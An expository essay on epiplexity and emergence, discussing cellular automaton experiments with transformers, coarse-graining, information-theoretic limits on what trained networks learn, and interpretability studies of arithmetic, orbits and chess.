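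In the 1990s, James Hanson and James Crutchfield analysed one-dimensional automata in terms of domains and particles. A domain is a region where the row repeats a regular pattern. The boundaries between domains, and defects within them, move and collide like particles. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* applies this method to automata that a genetic algorithm had evolved to carry out a computation. Its catalogues list each automaton's domains, its particles and their velocities, and the results of collisions between two particles, but leave out possible collisions among three.

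For rule 54, the background is a pattern of four cells that repeats along the row and returns to its starting form after four steps:

0001 → 1011 → 0100 → 1110 → 0001

*Randomized Cellular Automata* describes four types of particle on this background, two that travel in opposite directions and two that stay in place. In the list Martínez and colleagues compiled, a right-moving particle that meets a left-moving one can produce a right-moving, a left-moving or a stationary particle, depending on the gap between them and the background on either side. A good catalogue therefore needs several entries for the same pair.

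The particles also last a long time. According to *Computation and Universality* (2013), only 10 per cent of two-particle collisions and about 3 per cent of three-particle collisions annihilate the particles. In a long row, the share of 1s approaches one half so slowly that halving the remaining gap takes about a hundred times as many steps.

An observer can find these particles without knowing the rule. *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* (2021) used a method based on how often each local pattern occurs, which hides the common background and leaves the rarer structures visible. The method revealed many of the particles that Hanson and Crutchfield had found, without any information about the rule. A network that sees only rows of cells could in principle detect them too.

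Coarse-graining is another way to predict an automaton without following every cell. It replaces each group of cells with a single cell and looks for a new rule that governs the smaller row. The new rule has to be consistent with the old one:

C(Fᵗ(x)) = G(C(x)),

where x is the row, F the original rule, C the operation that shrinks the row, and G the new rule. In words, running the original rule for t steps and then shrinking the row must give the same result as shrinking it first and applying the new rule once. Rule 90, which sets each cell to its left neighbour XOR its right neighbour, is an easy example. After two steps, each cell equals the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right, because the middle cell enters twice and cancels out. Someone who looks only at every second cell, at every second step, therefore sees rule 90 again.

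In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for automata in all four of Stephen Wolfram's classes. Automata in class 1 settle into a uniform state, those in class 2 settle into repeating patterns, those in class 3 look random, and those in class 4 have moving structures that interact. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) notes that even rule 110, a class 4 automaton, became much simpler and predictable when coarse-grained.

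But coarse-graining alone is not enough to raise epiplexity. The coarse-grained rule can be as short as the original, and it leaves out the details of individual cells, which still count towards the log loss. A time limit makes the best model longer only if the regularities that predict those details take many bits to write down. Those regularities could be a large catalogue of particles and collisions, but not a simple law about averages.

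### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues compared three automata on a ring of 64 cells. They ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a random row so that short-lived patterns would disappear. Transformers with one to nine layers received the resulting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for 100 million tokens of these final rows, or about 1.6 million rows at one token per cell.

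| Rule | Next values for 111 to 000 | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 00001111 | Low | Low |
| 30 | 00011110 | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | 00110110 | Medium | High |

The programs that generate the three data sets differ only in one byte, the rule's table, and take the same number of steps to run. The tables for rules 30 and 54 differ in two of their eight entries. In each data set the starting row completely determines the final row, so a model with unlimited time would have no loss on the final rows.

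Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour. Over 48 steps every value moves 48 places to the right and flips an even number of times, so the final row is the starting row shifted round the ring. The networks learned this quickly, and their loss then stayed flat. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Networks in the hidden-input experiment had reached the lowest possible loss on four steps of rule 30, where each final cell depends on only nine starting cells. After 48 steps a final cell can depend on the whole ring.

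Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as the researchers used more compute. The final rows stayed partly unpredictable, but the networks learned far more than under the other two rules. Program length cannot explain the difference, since all three programs are equally short. The researchers measured only how much the networks learned and did not look inside them for particles.

The theorem about pseudorandom generators does not cover the rule 30 result, although the two are similar, because the theorem is about observers who do not know the seed. These networks received the starting row, which serves as the seed, and anyone who has it can compute the final row with 3,072 look-ups. Doing so for the whole data set takes about 5 billion look-ups, whereas even the smallest network in the experiment needs roughly a trillion arithmetic operations to process the data once.

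So the networks had enough arithmetic for a simulation but too few sequential steps. Each row of the automaton depends on the one before it, and a nine-layer network has only nine stages of processing in which to predict a cell. If epiplexity is defined by a limit on total running time, the best program for each of the three rules would run the rule in a loop, and all three would have nearly the same tiny epiplexity. The measured differences therefore apply to transformers trained in this way, not to programs in general. Finzi and colleagues note that the framework also allows restricting the models to a chosen class, such as the networks that a given training procedure can reach.

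### Predicting 64 steps directly or in stages

A second experiment gave some networks more sequential steps. The rule was again 54, now with 64 steps between the starting row and the final row. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others predicted rows at regular intervals on the way, so that each prediction could build on the one before. Finzi and colleagues call these looped models. They trained networks with up to 32 layers and tried five schedules:

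| Rows predicted | Steps between rows | Earlier cells that can affect a new cell | Possible patterns of those cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 64 | All 64 | About 18 quintillion |
| 2 | 32 | All 64 | About 18 quintillion |
| 4 | 16 | 33 | About 8.6 billion |
| 8 | 8 | 17 | 131,072 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 | 512 |

After k steps, a cell can depend on 2k + 1 cells of the earlier row, up to the size of the ring. In the schedule with 16 rows, the network only has to learn a function of nine cells and apply it repeatedly. Only this staged schedule ever gave a shorter two-part code than direct prediction. The researchers suggest that the other three still required long jumps and so saved too little to make up for the extra rows.

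Those extra rows count against the staged models in two ways. The compute budget includes the time needed to process them, and the code length includes the loss on every row, not just the last. This can only overstate the loss on the final row, because

log 1/P(final row) ≤ log 1/P(all 16 rows).

A network that simulates the rule perfectly has zero loss on every row, so its two sides are equal.

At low compute, direct prediction gave a shorter code than predicting 16 rows. As compute increased, the total code length fell while epiplexity rose, so the networks were learning more structure and predicting better. At a certain budget, the models that predicted 16 rows became the better choice, and total code length and epiplexity both dropped abruptly. Below that budget, these models probably had too little compute to carry the simulation through. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks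 had been recognising more and more kinds of particle and collision, while the 16-row networks learned the simple rule. Both explanations fit the code lengths, but the researchers did not check them against the networks' internal activity.

The drop in epiplexity is much better evidence than the rise. More compute usually lets a network absorb more from any structured data, so almost any account would predict a rise. But if a model learns emergent regularities only because it lacks the compute to simulate the automaton, it should stop needing them once it has enough, and its epiplexity should fall. If epiplexity simply grew with network size or training time, it would keep rising instead. The automaton, its rule and the final rows are the same before and after the drop.

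However, the researchers chose the schedule and supplied the intermediate rows for training, so the networks did not discover the staged method themselves. In principle, a direct network with 32 layers could also have simulated the automaton by doing two steps in each layer, but the abrupt drop came only with the staged models.

Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare in natural data. A drop requires a much simpler program that predicts the data, and the model must have enough compute to run it. A photograph or a page of text may ultimately follow from simple laws of physics, but simulating the world from those laws would take more compute than any physical observer could have. They therefore expect additional compute to keep revealing more structure in natural data. If they are right, the same test can't be run on language models, because nobody can raise the compute budget far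 enough to simulate the source of human text and check whether the extra structure disappears.

### A formal definition of emergence

The definition of emergence that Finzi and colleagues propose compares two observers with different time limits. Let Φ be a rule that turns one board of n cells into the next, Φᵏ the same rule applied k times, and X a random starting board. The rule and its starting boards are epiplexity-emergent if there are two time limits, T₁ and T₂, with T₁ growing more slowly than T₂, and a number of steps k that may depend on n, such that as n grows

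S_{T₁}(Φ(X) | X, n) − S_{T₂}(Φ(X) | X, n) = Θ(1),

S_{T₁}(Φᵏ(X) | X, n, k) − S_{T₂}(Φᵏ(X) | X, n, k) = ω(1).

Θ(1) means that the difference stays within fixed bounds, and ω(1) means that it eventually exceeds any bound. The first line therefore requires that the two observers need programs of about the same length to predict one step. The second requires that the observer with less time needs a longer program to predict k steps, and that the difference in length grows without limit as the board gets larger.

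In the Game of Life, both observers can predict one step by applying the rule. To predict k steps, the observer with more time applies the rule k times, while the other has to rely on a catalogue of objects. The gap in epiplexity grows without limit only if the best catalogue keeps getting longer as the board gets larger.

Discover's *Mathematicians Prove the Omniperiodicity of Conway's Game of Life* reports that oscillators exist for every possible period, so there are plenty of objects to put in the catalogue. But an object should get an entry only if it appears often enough to save at least as many bits as its description takes up. A particular pattern of 20 cells has about one chance in a million of appearing at any given place on a random board. A board with a thousand cells will almost never contain it, while a board with a billion will start with about a thousand copies. Larger boards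 therefore plausibly justify longer catalogues.

Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition. They expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the emergent behaviour. A proof would also have to show that no short program can predict as well as the catalogue within the smaller time limit. They offer the rule 54 experiment as empirical evidence that some automaton meets the definition, but the experiment used a ring of fixed size, and the definition is about what happens as the size grows.

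An automaton is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation when given a suitable starting row. Universality limits shortcuts because a method that quickly predicted such an automaton from every starting row would also speed up every other computation.

An appendix to the epiplexity paper states that rule 54 has been proven Turing-complete, which appears to be a mistake. The well-known proof is Cook's for rule 110, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, which confirmed a conjecture Wolfram made in 1985. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram only expects that someone will eventually find a proof for rule 54, and *Computation and Universality* noted in 2013 that nobody had offered one. The Game of Life is universal, and Wolfram dates the first outline of a proof to the 1970s.

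The experiments do not depend on whether rule 54 is universal. Proving it universal would not prove emergence in the formal sense either, because universality depends on carefully arranged starting rows, while epiplexity is an average over random ones. A short program might predict almost all random rows well and fail only on the rare ones that encode a difficult computation.

### Chaos and chess

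Finzi and colleagues give two further examples that do not involve automata. The first is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in which three numbers change over time according to three short equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − βz,

where σ, ρ and β are constants. For the usual constants, the system is chaotic. The distance between two nearby starting points grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 1.1 units of time, a period known as the Lyapunov time. Each such period uses up about 1.44 bits of whatever precision the observer had at the start.

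The researchers trained a language model to predict a system's state 30 Lyapunov times after a random starting point, given ten bits for each of the point's three coordinates. Ten bits are enough to predict only about seven Lyapunov times ahead. The model's loss and epiplexity were nearly the same as when it modeled the later states without seeing the starting point, so it had learned nothing useful about individual paths. But it had learned where the system tends to be. Over a long time the paths trace a butterfly shape, and 3,000 points sampled from the model reproduced that shape reasonably well.

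The butterfly is not obvious from the equations, and researchers normally find it by running the equations on a computer. Finzi and colleagues write that, for an observer with limited computation, the butterfly's epiplexity may be larger than the length of the equations, but they do not demonstrate this. A short program could run the equations for a long time, count how often the system visits each region, and use the counts as probabilities. It would have to do this only once for the whole data set, so it might well finish within the time limit.

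The paths may also be unpredictable for a different reason than in the automaton experiments. If the simulation started from more precise numbers than the network received, the network lacked the information needed to predict the paths, and no amount of computation could have replaced it.

The second example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. A short program could play perfect chess using minimax, which works backwards from the end of the game and assumes that each side always chooses its best move, but it would be impossibly slow. Finzi and colleagues contrast this program with AlphaZero's network, which has tens of millions of parameters. A player without enough time to run minimax benefits from knowing what the pieces are worth and which positions are promising.

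The number of parameters overstates how much the network has learned, though, for the same reason that file size does. AlphaZero's training program is short too, so anyone who can repeat the thousands of processor-hours of training could rebuild the network from a brief description.

AlphaZero also does not learn by maximum likelihood from a fixed data set. It trains its network to imitate the moves its own search selects and to predict who will win. As the network improves, the search improves and the training data change. The network therefore has no fixed source distribution to match, so AlphaZero does not directly test the distribution-matching view. A closer test would train a network by maximum likelihood on moves from perfect play. The source would be minimax, a short program that would take the network too long to run. Chess programmers have already computed perfect play for all positions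 with up to seven pieces, so the data for this experiment exist.

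## Is the extra structure new information or the source's rule worked out?

Every entry in a catalogue of gliders follows from the 18-entry table of the Game of Life, and the rules of chess determine which positions are won. A sceptic can therefore accept all these experiments and still deny that any model learned something its source lacked. On this deflationary view, a trained network contains only consequences of the source's rule that training computed in advance. Two theorems support this view, and both apply to neural networks.

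### What processing cannot add

One theorem concerns mutual information, written I(X; W), which is the number of bits by which seeing X reduces the lowest possible expected log loss on W. If a procedure computes Y from X alone, with or without extra coin tosses, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

By the data processing inequality, if a procedure produces Y from X without further access to W, Y cannot carry more information about W than X does. Anyone who has X could run the procedure, so seeing Y as well would not help them predict W. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and one that lands heads with probability 0.3. A single toss reduces the entropy of the choice from 1 bit to 0.881 bits, so the toss carries 0.119 bits about it. Copying the result a thousand times, or training a network on the copies, cannot raise that figure. Likewise, a network trained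 on data from some mechanism cannot hold more information about the mechanism than the data did.

A deterministic function cannot raise entropy. For example, a throw of two dice has an entropy of 5.17 bits, but their total has 3.27 bits.

The other theorem is the equivalent for Kolmogorov complexity:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

A program can output f(x) by running the shortest program for x and then applying f. The constant c covers the code that joins the two. The resulting limit is very low for the networks trained on rule 54. The random starting rows in such an experiment normally come from a pseudorandom generator, so anyone with the seed, the rule and the training code can reproduce the trained network exactly. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most the length of a program containing all three, however large the file of weights is.

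Finzi and colleagues accept both theorems. They note that the theorems seem to make synthetic data worthless, even though it improves language models. They explain this by arguing that both theorems assume an observer with unlimited computation, for whom a description of AlphaZero's training algorithm is as good as the trained network.

When the model's computing time is limited, a deterministic program can add a lot of information. For example, a pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long output that looks random. If a transformation is reversible, it can raise S_T + H_T by at most the length of a program that undoes it, plus a constant, as long as the model has time to run that program. The transformation itself must also be short and fast, because the model has to be able to sample. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants to create interesting data to use functions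 without simple, fast inverses. Lacking such an inverse isn't enough, because a pseudorandom generator also lacks one and produces only noise.

In June 2026 the computer scientist Judea Pearl asked where the paradox was, since a stored answer needs no computation and an implicit one does. His point is largely consistent with the paper on epiplexity that Andrew Gordon Wilson co-wrote, which calls its paradoxes "apparent" and resolves them by limiting computation. The paradox arises when people use entropy or Kolmogorov complexity to measure what a learner gains from data, because both treat an answer as already available once something implies it, even if it still has to be computed.

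### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers have long argued about a similar question, whether deduction produces new information. In the theory of information that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap published in the 1950s, the information in a statement depends on which possibilities it excludes. The clues of a well-made sudoku determine every other cell, so completing the grid excludes no further possibilities and, by this measure, adds no information. The same is true of proving a theorem from axioms. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

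Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information reflects every contradiction among the possibilities, including those that only a long analysis would reveal. Surface information reflects only the contradictions visible at a given level of analysis, and deeper levels involve more objects in relation to each other. As the analysis deepens, the reasoner finds more contradictions and rules out more possibilities, so surface information grows while depth information stays the same. No mechanical procedure can find all the contradictions, because logic with "all" and "some" is undecidable.

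This leaves out propositional logic, which uses only words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". A truth table can settle every question in it, so on Hintikka's account proofs in propositional logic are uninformative. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected to this in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009). The truth table doubles with each additional statement, reaching about 10³⁰ rows with 100 statements, and no known method is fast in every case.

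They grade an inference by how many temporary assumptions we have to nest to reach the conclusion. Suppose we know "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C". To conclude C, we first assume A is true, which gives C, and then assume A is false, which gives B and therefore C. Neither assumption is part of what we knew. For any fixed number of nested assumptions, checking an inference takes polynomial time, but the degree of the polynomial increases with that number.

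Epiplexity also depends on a time limit, but it counts the bits in a method worth keeping because it helps reach many conclusions, while D'Agostino and Floridi grade the difficulty of reaching one. The solution to one sudoku doesn't help with the next, so it doesn't belong in the model part of a two-part code, but a solving technique may. The technique does follow from the rules of sudoku, as the deflationary view holds, but so do billions of useless facts, and the rules don't identify which are worth storing.

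*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025), a blog post that explains the theory, makes a similar point about mathematics. A short program can list every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts by testing every finite string. A predictor without time for that search would probably need a longer program containing the patterns that recur most often in proofs. The post doesn't test this, and the result would depend on how often each theorem appears in the data. If most of the theorems were trivial variations on each other, few proof techniques would save enough bits to justify including them in the model.

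### Does the definition produce its own result?

For sources with hidden inputs, the definition of epiplexity creates the gap between model and source by requiring the model to compute probabilities, which the source never has to do. But the distribution-matching view also relies on this requirement, because its first premise compares log losses.

The requirement also has little to do with emergence. In the rule 54 experiments, a network that only had to output the final row, without probabilities, would have had just as few sequential steps to compute it.

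The definition also counts one bit of program as equal to one bit of log loss. This is natural when measuring the length of a message, but it also makes epiplexity grow with the amount of data. The amount of structure in a source therefore also depends on the size of the data set.

Even then, the best model may be only slightly better than a much shorter one. According to the scaling formula for a trillion tokens of language, training on half as many tokens reduces the estimated length of the model by 39 per cent but makes the total code only about 0.5 per cent longer.

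As a result, the choice of reference machine can matter more than it does for Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose two programs compete on one machine, and a second machine's language makes program B 20 bits longer:

| | Model + data, first machine | Model + data, second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1,000 + 9,000 = 10,000 bits | 1,000 + 9,000 = 10,000 bits |
| Program B | 5,000 + 4,990 = 9,990 bits | 5,020 + 4,990 = 10,010 bits |
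| Epiplexity | 5,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

The lowest total changes by only 10 bits, but epiplexity falls by 4,000, because it is the length of whichever program has the lowest total. This is a serious weakness when two programs have nearly equal totals. A safe proof that a model needs more structure than its source would have to show that every program with a total close to the minimum is much longer than the source's program.

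Epiplexity's dependence on the time limit is easier to defend. Finzi and colleagues intend it, since the same string can be random to one observer and structured to another. Epiplexity is a definite number once the machine, the data set and the time limit are fixed. Without these details, a claim about the structure in some data is incomplete, much like a claim about speed without a frame of reference.

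### The logarithmic bound and the measured values

The proved lower bound on epiplexity grows only logarithmically, partly because the theorem assumes only ordinary cryptographic security. That assumption ensures only that the fraction of secret keys for which a given short program predicts well shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial, so the proof can rule out only programs of logarithmic length. If no efficient test had an advantage of more than 2^(−√m) against an m-bit key, the same argument would rule out programs of up to about √m bits. For strings of a million bits, that is roughly 450 bits instead of about 20. But a stronger bound would not refute the distribution-matching view, because the source in this proof contains the whole key.

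A different problem with the measured values of epiplexity is that they leave out the length of the training code, which Finzi and colleagues treat as a small constant. For an artificial source, that code and a few lines that generate the training data completely describe the trained network. Rebuilding the network from them takes about as much computation as training it did, and the time limit used in the estimates already allows for a training run. For requential coding, the program also has to train a teacher, which increases the computation by a small factor.

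So for cellular automata and other artificial sources with fast programs, a short program can predict as well as the trained network in a similar amount of time. The much larger measured code lengths show how much a learner has to absorb from the data if it doesn't already have the source's program. They are worth measuring because real learners don't start with that program, but they aren't evidence that the shortest fast predictor is longer than the source's program.

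The shortest predictor would be much longer only if it needed methods that run quickly but that a short program couldn't discover within the time limit. Fast factoring methods may be an example. Mathematicians took decades to develop them, and blindly searching through all programs thousands of lines long would take far longer than trial division. The objection also doesn't apply to the estimates for human text, because nobody has a short program that generates it.

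### The cryptographic assumption in late 2026

The theorems about pseudorandom generators and high-epiplexity sources assume that one-way functions exist. This assumption would be false if P equalled NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Any function that is quick to compute would then be quick to invert, because anyone can check a proposed input by running the function on it.

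Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to establish the assumption. It would show that some cases of certain problems are hard, but a one-way function must be hard to invert on nearly all random inputs. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* is therefore misleading when it says that pseudorandom generators use an NP-hard problem. Nobody has built a generator whose security follows from NP-hardness alone.

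The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), refuted in October 2026, was much stronger. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that beats this limit. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October without human input. A month after these announcements, the mathematical consultant Cook reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

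The gain is tiny for problems of realistic size. With base-2 logarithms, the factor log log n/√(log n) in OpenAI's exponent is 1 for 65,536 variables and falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique practical solvers use.

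The algorithm also covers only conditions with a fixed number of variables. Computational Complexity explained in October that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It doesn't help with a typical cipher either. The key may have only 128 bits, but a formula describing the encryption needs a variable for nearly every step of the calculation, so trying all the keys is still faster.

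The refutation does affect some of the sources discussed here. In the OR circuits that Kearns and colleagues studied, finding an output's probability means counting the settings of the hidden bits that satisfy certain small conditions. Both new algorithms can count solutions as well as find them. If each output has at most a fixed number of inputs, OpenAI's version can compute these probabilities in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for any c above zero, once n, the number of hidden bits, is large enough. Cryptographers have also proposed one-way functions in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Inverting these functions can't require 2^(cn) steps, but it may still take more than polynomial time, which is all the epiplexity theorems need.

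P versus NP is still open. Fortnow believes solving it will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own. He also argues that AI is delivering many of the benefits people once expected from P = NP without breaking cryptography, and asks what else a proof of P = NP would now make possible.

Even if one-way functions don't exist, smaller gaps in difficulty might remain. Finzi and colleagues mention a 1978 scheme by Ralph Merkle for agreeing on a secret key in public. One person publishes a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a label and a key. The other solves one at random and announces its label, so both know which key to use. An eavesdropper has to solve about half a million puzzles to find that key, which takes 500 billion steps instead of a million. A gap of that size can rule out a method for a model with a fixed compute budget.

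### The same data in two orders

As with two primes and their product, a learner's loss can depend on the order of the data, although the total entropy is the same either way:

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y).

Finzi and colleagues prove that this equality fails for time-bounded entropy if Y = f(X), where X is a uniformly random string of n bits and f is a one-way function that gives every input a different output. The total entropy is higher for predicting Y and then X than for predicting X and then Y, and as n grows, the difference exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

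They tested this with eight steps of rule 30 on rings of different sizes. Transformers reached the lowest possible loss when the starting row came first, but not when the final row came first. They also wrote a program to show that a transformer can compute the final row from the starting row.

They describe rule 30 as a conjectured one-way function, but eight steps are too few for that. The method that recovers hidden cells after four steps works here too. Each final cell now depends on 17 starting cells, so anyone who has the final row and knows 16 neighbouring starting cells can work out the next one to the left, and so on around the ring. A program can try all 65,536 possibilities for those 16 cells and keep the ones that match the whole final row. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the ring. The experiment therefore shows that one direction was harder for the networks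 to learn, but doesn't establish that it is harder for every efficient program.

### Two meanings of "contain"

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a source to contain something. If a source contains whatever its rule implies, the distribution-matching view is correct for artificial sources but not very informative. The Game of Life is universal, and a large enough random board will include the starting pattern for any computation. By this standard, the Game of Life with a random starting board contains every computer program, including any network that might be trained on it, so the view places no limit on what a model can learn.

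If a source contains only the steps its program carries out, the view could be false, and for some sources it is. For example, the three-bit source never computes a hidden bit from its own output, but the best predictor has to. Defenders can reply that the extra step is only one XOR, and that the abrupt drop for rule 54 shows that networks with enough compute can do without extra structure. Both points are true, but neither shows that the extra structure is a mistake when compute is limited.

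The length of the shortest fast predictor for a given source doesn't depend on how we define "contain" or "information". Even if Pearl is entirely right about stored and implicit answers, it is still an open mathematical question whether that predictor can be longer than the source's program by more than any fixed number of bits.

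## Do trained networks learn general structure or narrow shortcuts, and does it transfer?

Epiplexity counts the bits in a model, regardless of what they do. A network with a long learned program may contain general methods or thousands of special cases, and special cases usually take more bits. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, while a table of past planetary positions can fill a book. A high epiplexity might mean that a network learned a lot that is useful elsewhere, or that it missed a short general law. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining networks' internal workings and by testing whether training on one kind of data helps with another.

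### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The data source adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more.

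The network used a different method. It represented each number a by the sines and cosines of the angles 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. It combined the angles of the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ,

and gave each candidate answer c a score close to

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, the cosine at each frequency is 1. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

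Nanda and colleagues found this method by taking the Fourier transform of the network's weights, which splits them into waves of different frequencies. Only a few frequencies were strong. Removing these ruined the network's answers, while removing the others slightly improved them.

Early in training, the network had only memorised the training pairs and failed on all the others. Thousands of steps later, still training on the same pairs, it quickly became accurate on the others too, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The general, trigonometric method had been growing gradually while the memorised answers hid it, and a penalty on large weights then removed those answers.

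The source contains no sines or cosines. Its rule only requires adding two numbers and, if necessary, subtracting 113. That takes far less computation than the network used, so a lack of computing time doesn't explain why the network used sines and cosines. The source's rule is still the shortest fast program for this data. The extra structure comes from the kinds of calculation that a transformer's layers do easily.

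Ziqian Zhong and colleagues supported this explanation in *The Clock and the Pizza*, also from 2023. They found that changing the architecture could lead networks to a second method, which averages the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both methods are versions of a more abstract one, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates and the groups together leave only one.

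### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text that contains little of it. In their 2024 paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several models, including Llama 3 8B, answer short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt and checked whether the answer changed. A small fraction of the neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

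Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One, for example, was active when the result lay between about 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to remainders or to two equal numbers. The answer depends on the combined effect of several neurons. If one group raises the probability of results from 150 to 180 and another raises the probability of results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and further neurons are needed to single out one of them. Disabling the neurons for a given pattern reduced accuracy more on prompts that fit the pattern than on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

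Later work makes the heuristics look less arbitrary. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three language models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for overall size. To add two numbers, the models appear to combine the numbers' angles on these circles, much as Nanda's network did. A neuron that is active for results ending in 8 may therefore be responding to one part of the circle that repeats every 10. If so, the heuristics and the helix are descriptions of the same mechanism at different levels.

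Anthropic studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the total along one path and looked up the last digit of 6 + 9 along another. The feature for 6 + 9 is like an entry in a lookup table and covers only that pair of digits, but the model reused it in quite different texts, such as when it predicted a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

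### Orbits without Newton's law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for a general law more directly in their 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated planets orbiting stars using Newton's law, under which the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new orbits its predictions were almost perfect.

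They tested whether the network had learned the law by fine-tuning it on a small amount of data to predict the forces instead of the positions. A network that already represented the force should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The formulas they found to match its predictions were complicated, looked nothing like Newton's law, and differed between samples of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned heuristics specific to its task.

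The network didn't readily apply the law in this test, but it may still have learned something general about orbits. A planet moves along an ellipse when the pull of its star dominates, and its past positions determine the ellipse and the planet's speed at each point. Johannes Kepler described planetary motion this way decades before Newton explained it. A network that extended these ellipses would predict positions very well but would not calculate the forces.

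The result is awkward for both the distribution-matching view and its critics. The network came close to matching the source's predictions without learning the source's rule, so a low log loss doesn't guarantee that a model contains even the structure that produced the data. But the structure the network learned instead didn't transfer to a closely related task.

### The same chess games in two orders

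Finzi and colleagues tested transfer by changing only the order of the data. They took games from the chess website Lichess and wrote each one in two ways, once with the moves followed by the final board and once with the final board followed by the moves. Someone who has the moves can find the final board just by following them, but someone who has only the final board must work out how the game might have reached it.

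The researchers trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters of these games. With little compute, the order made almost no difference. With more compute, the board-first data gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. They think that models learn only surface statistics in small training runs, which are the same in both orders, and that in longer runs models have to represent the board in more detail when it comes first.

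They then fine-tuned a 24-layer model with 10 million parameters from each order on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The first task was to solve Lichess puzzles rated above 2,000 for difficulty. The second was to sort positions into nine classes, from a large advantage for one side to a large advantage for the other. The correct classes came from the chess engine Stockfish, which measures advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The middle class covered advantages up to half a pawn, and the two outer classes began at eight pawns.

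The board-first model matched the moves-first model on the puzzles and was significantly more accurate at judging positions, even though its training loss was higher. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore have meant picking the one that was worse at judging positions.

The format of the judging task could explain part of this result more simply. The task gives the model a board and then asks for the class, which resembles the board-first data. The moves-first model had been trained on boards only at the end of a game, with nothing to predict after them. But the puzzles consist of moves, which suits the moves-first model, and the board-first model still did equally well on them. That favours the explanation that the board-first model had learned more about chess. Separating the two explanations would require testing both models on the judging task in each format.

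### Pretraining on cellular automata

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could gain general abilities from training on an elementary cellular automaton. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each of many rules. Each example contained 60 rows of 100 cells, one row per time step, and the model predicted either the next row or the row five steps later. They then froze the trained layers and fitted only new input and output layers for other tasks, so any difference between the models had to come from what the frozen layers had learned.

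The researchers tested the models on an easy and a hard set of puzzles in which coloured shapes change from step to step, on the game of Nim, and on predicting strong players' chess moves. They measured accuracy on chess and learning speed on the other tasks. Models generally did better if they were trained on rules with more complex output, meaning output in which a compression method finds many different substrings. The correlation between complexity and performance was 0.73 for the easy puzzles, 0.63 for Nim, 0.44 for chess and 0.39 for the hard puzzles, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Models trained on class 4 rules, which produce moving structures that interact, were the best at chess.

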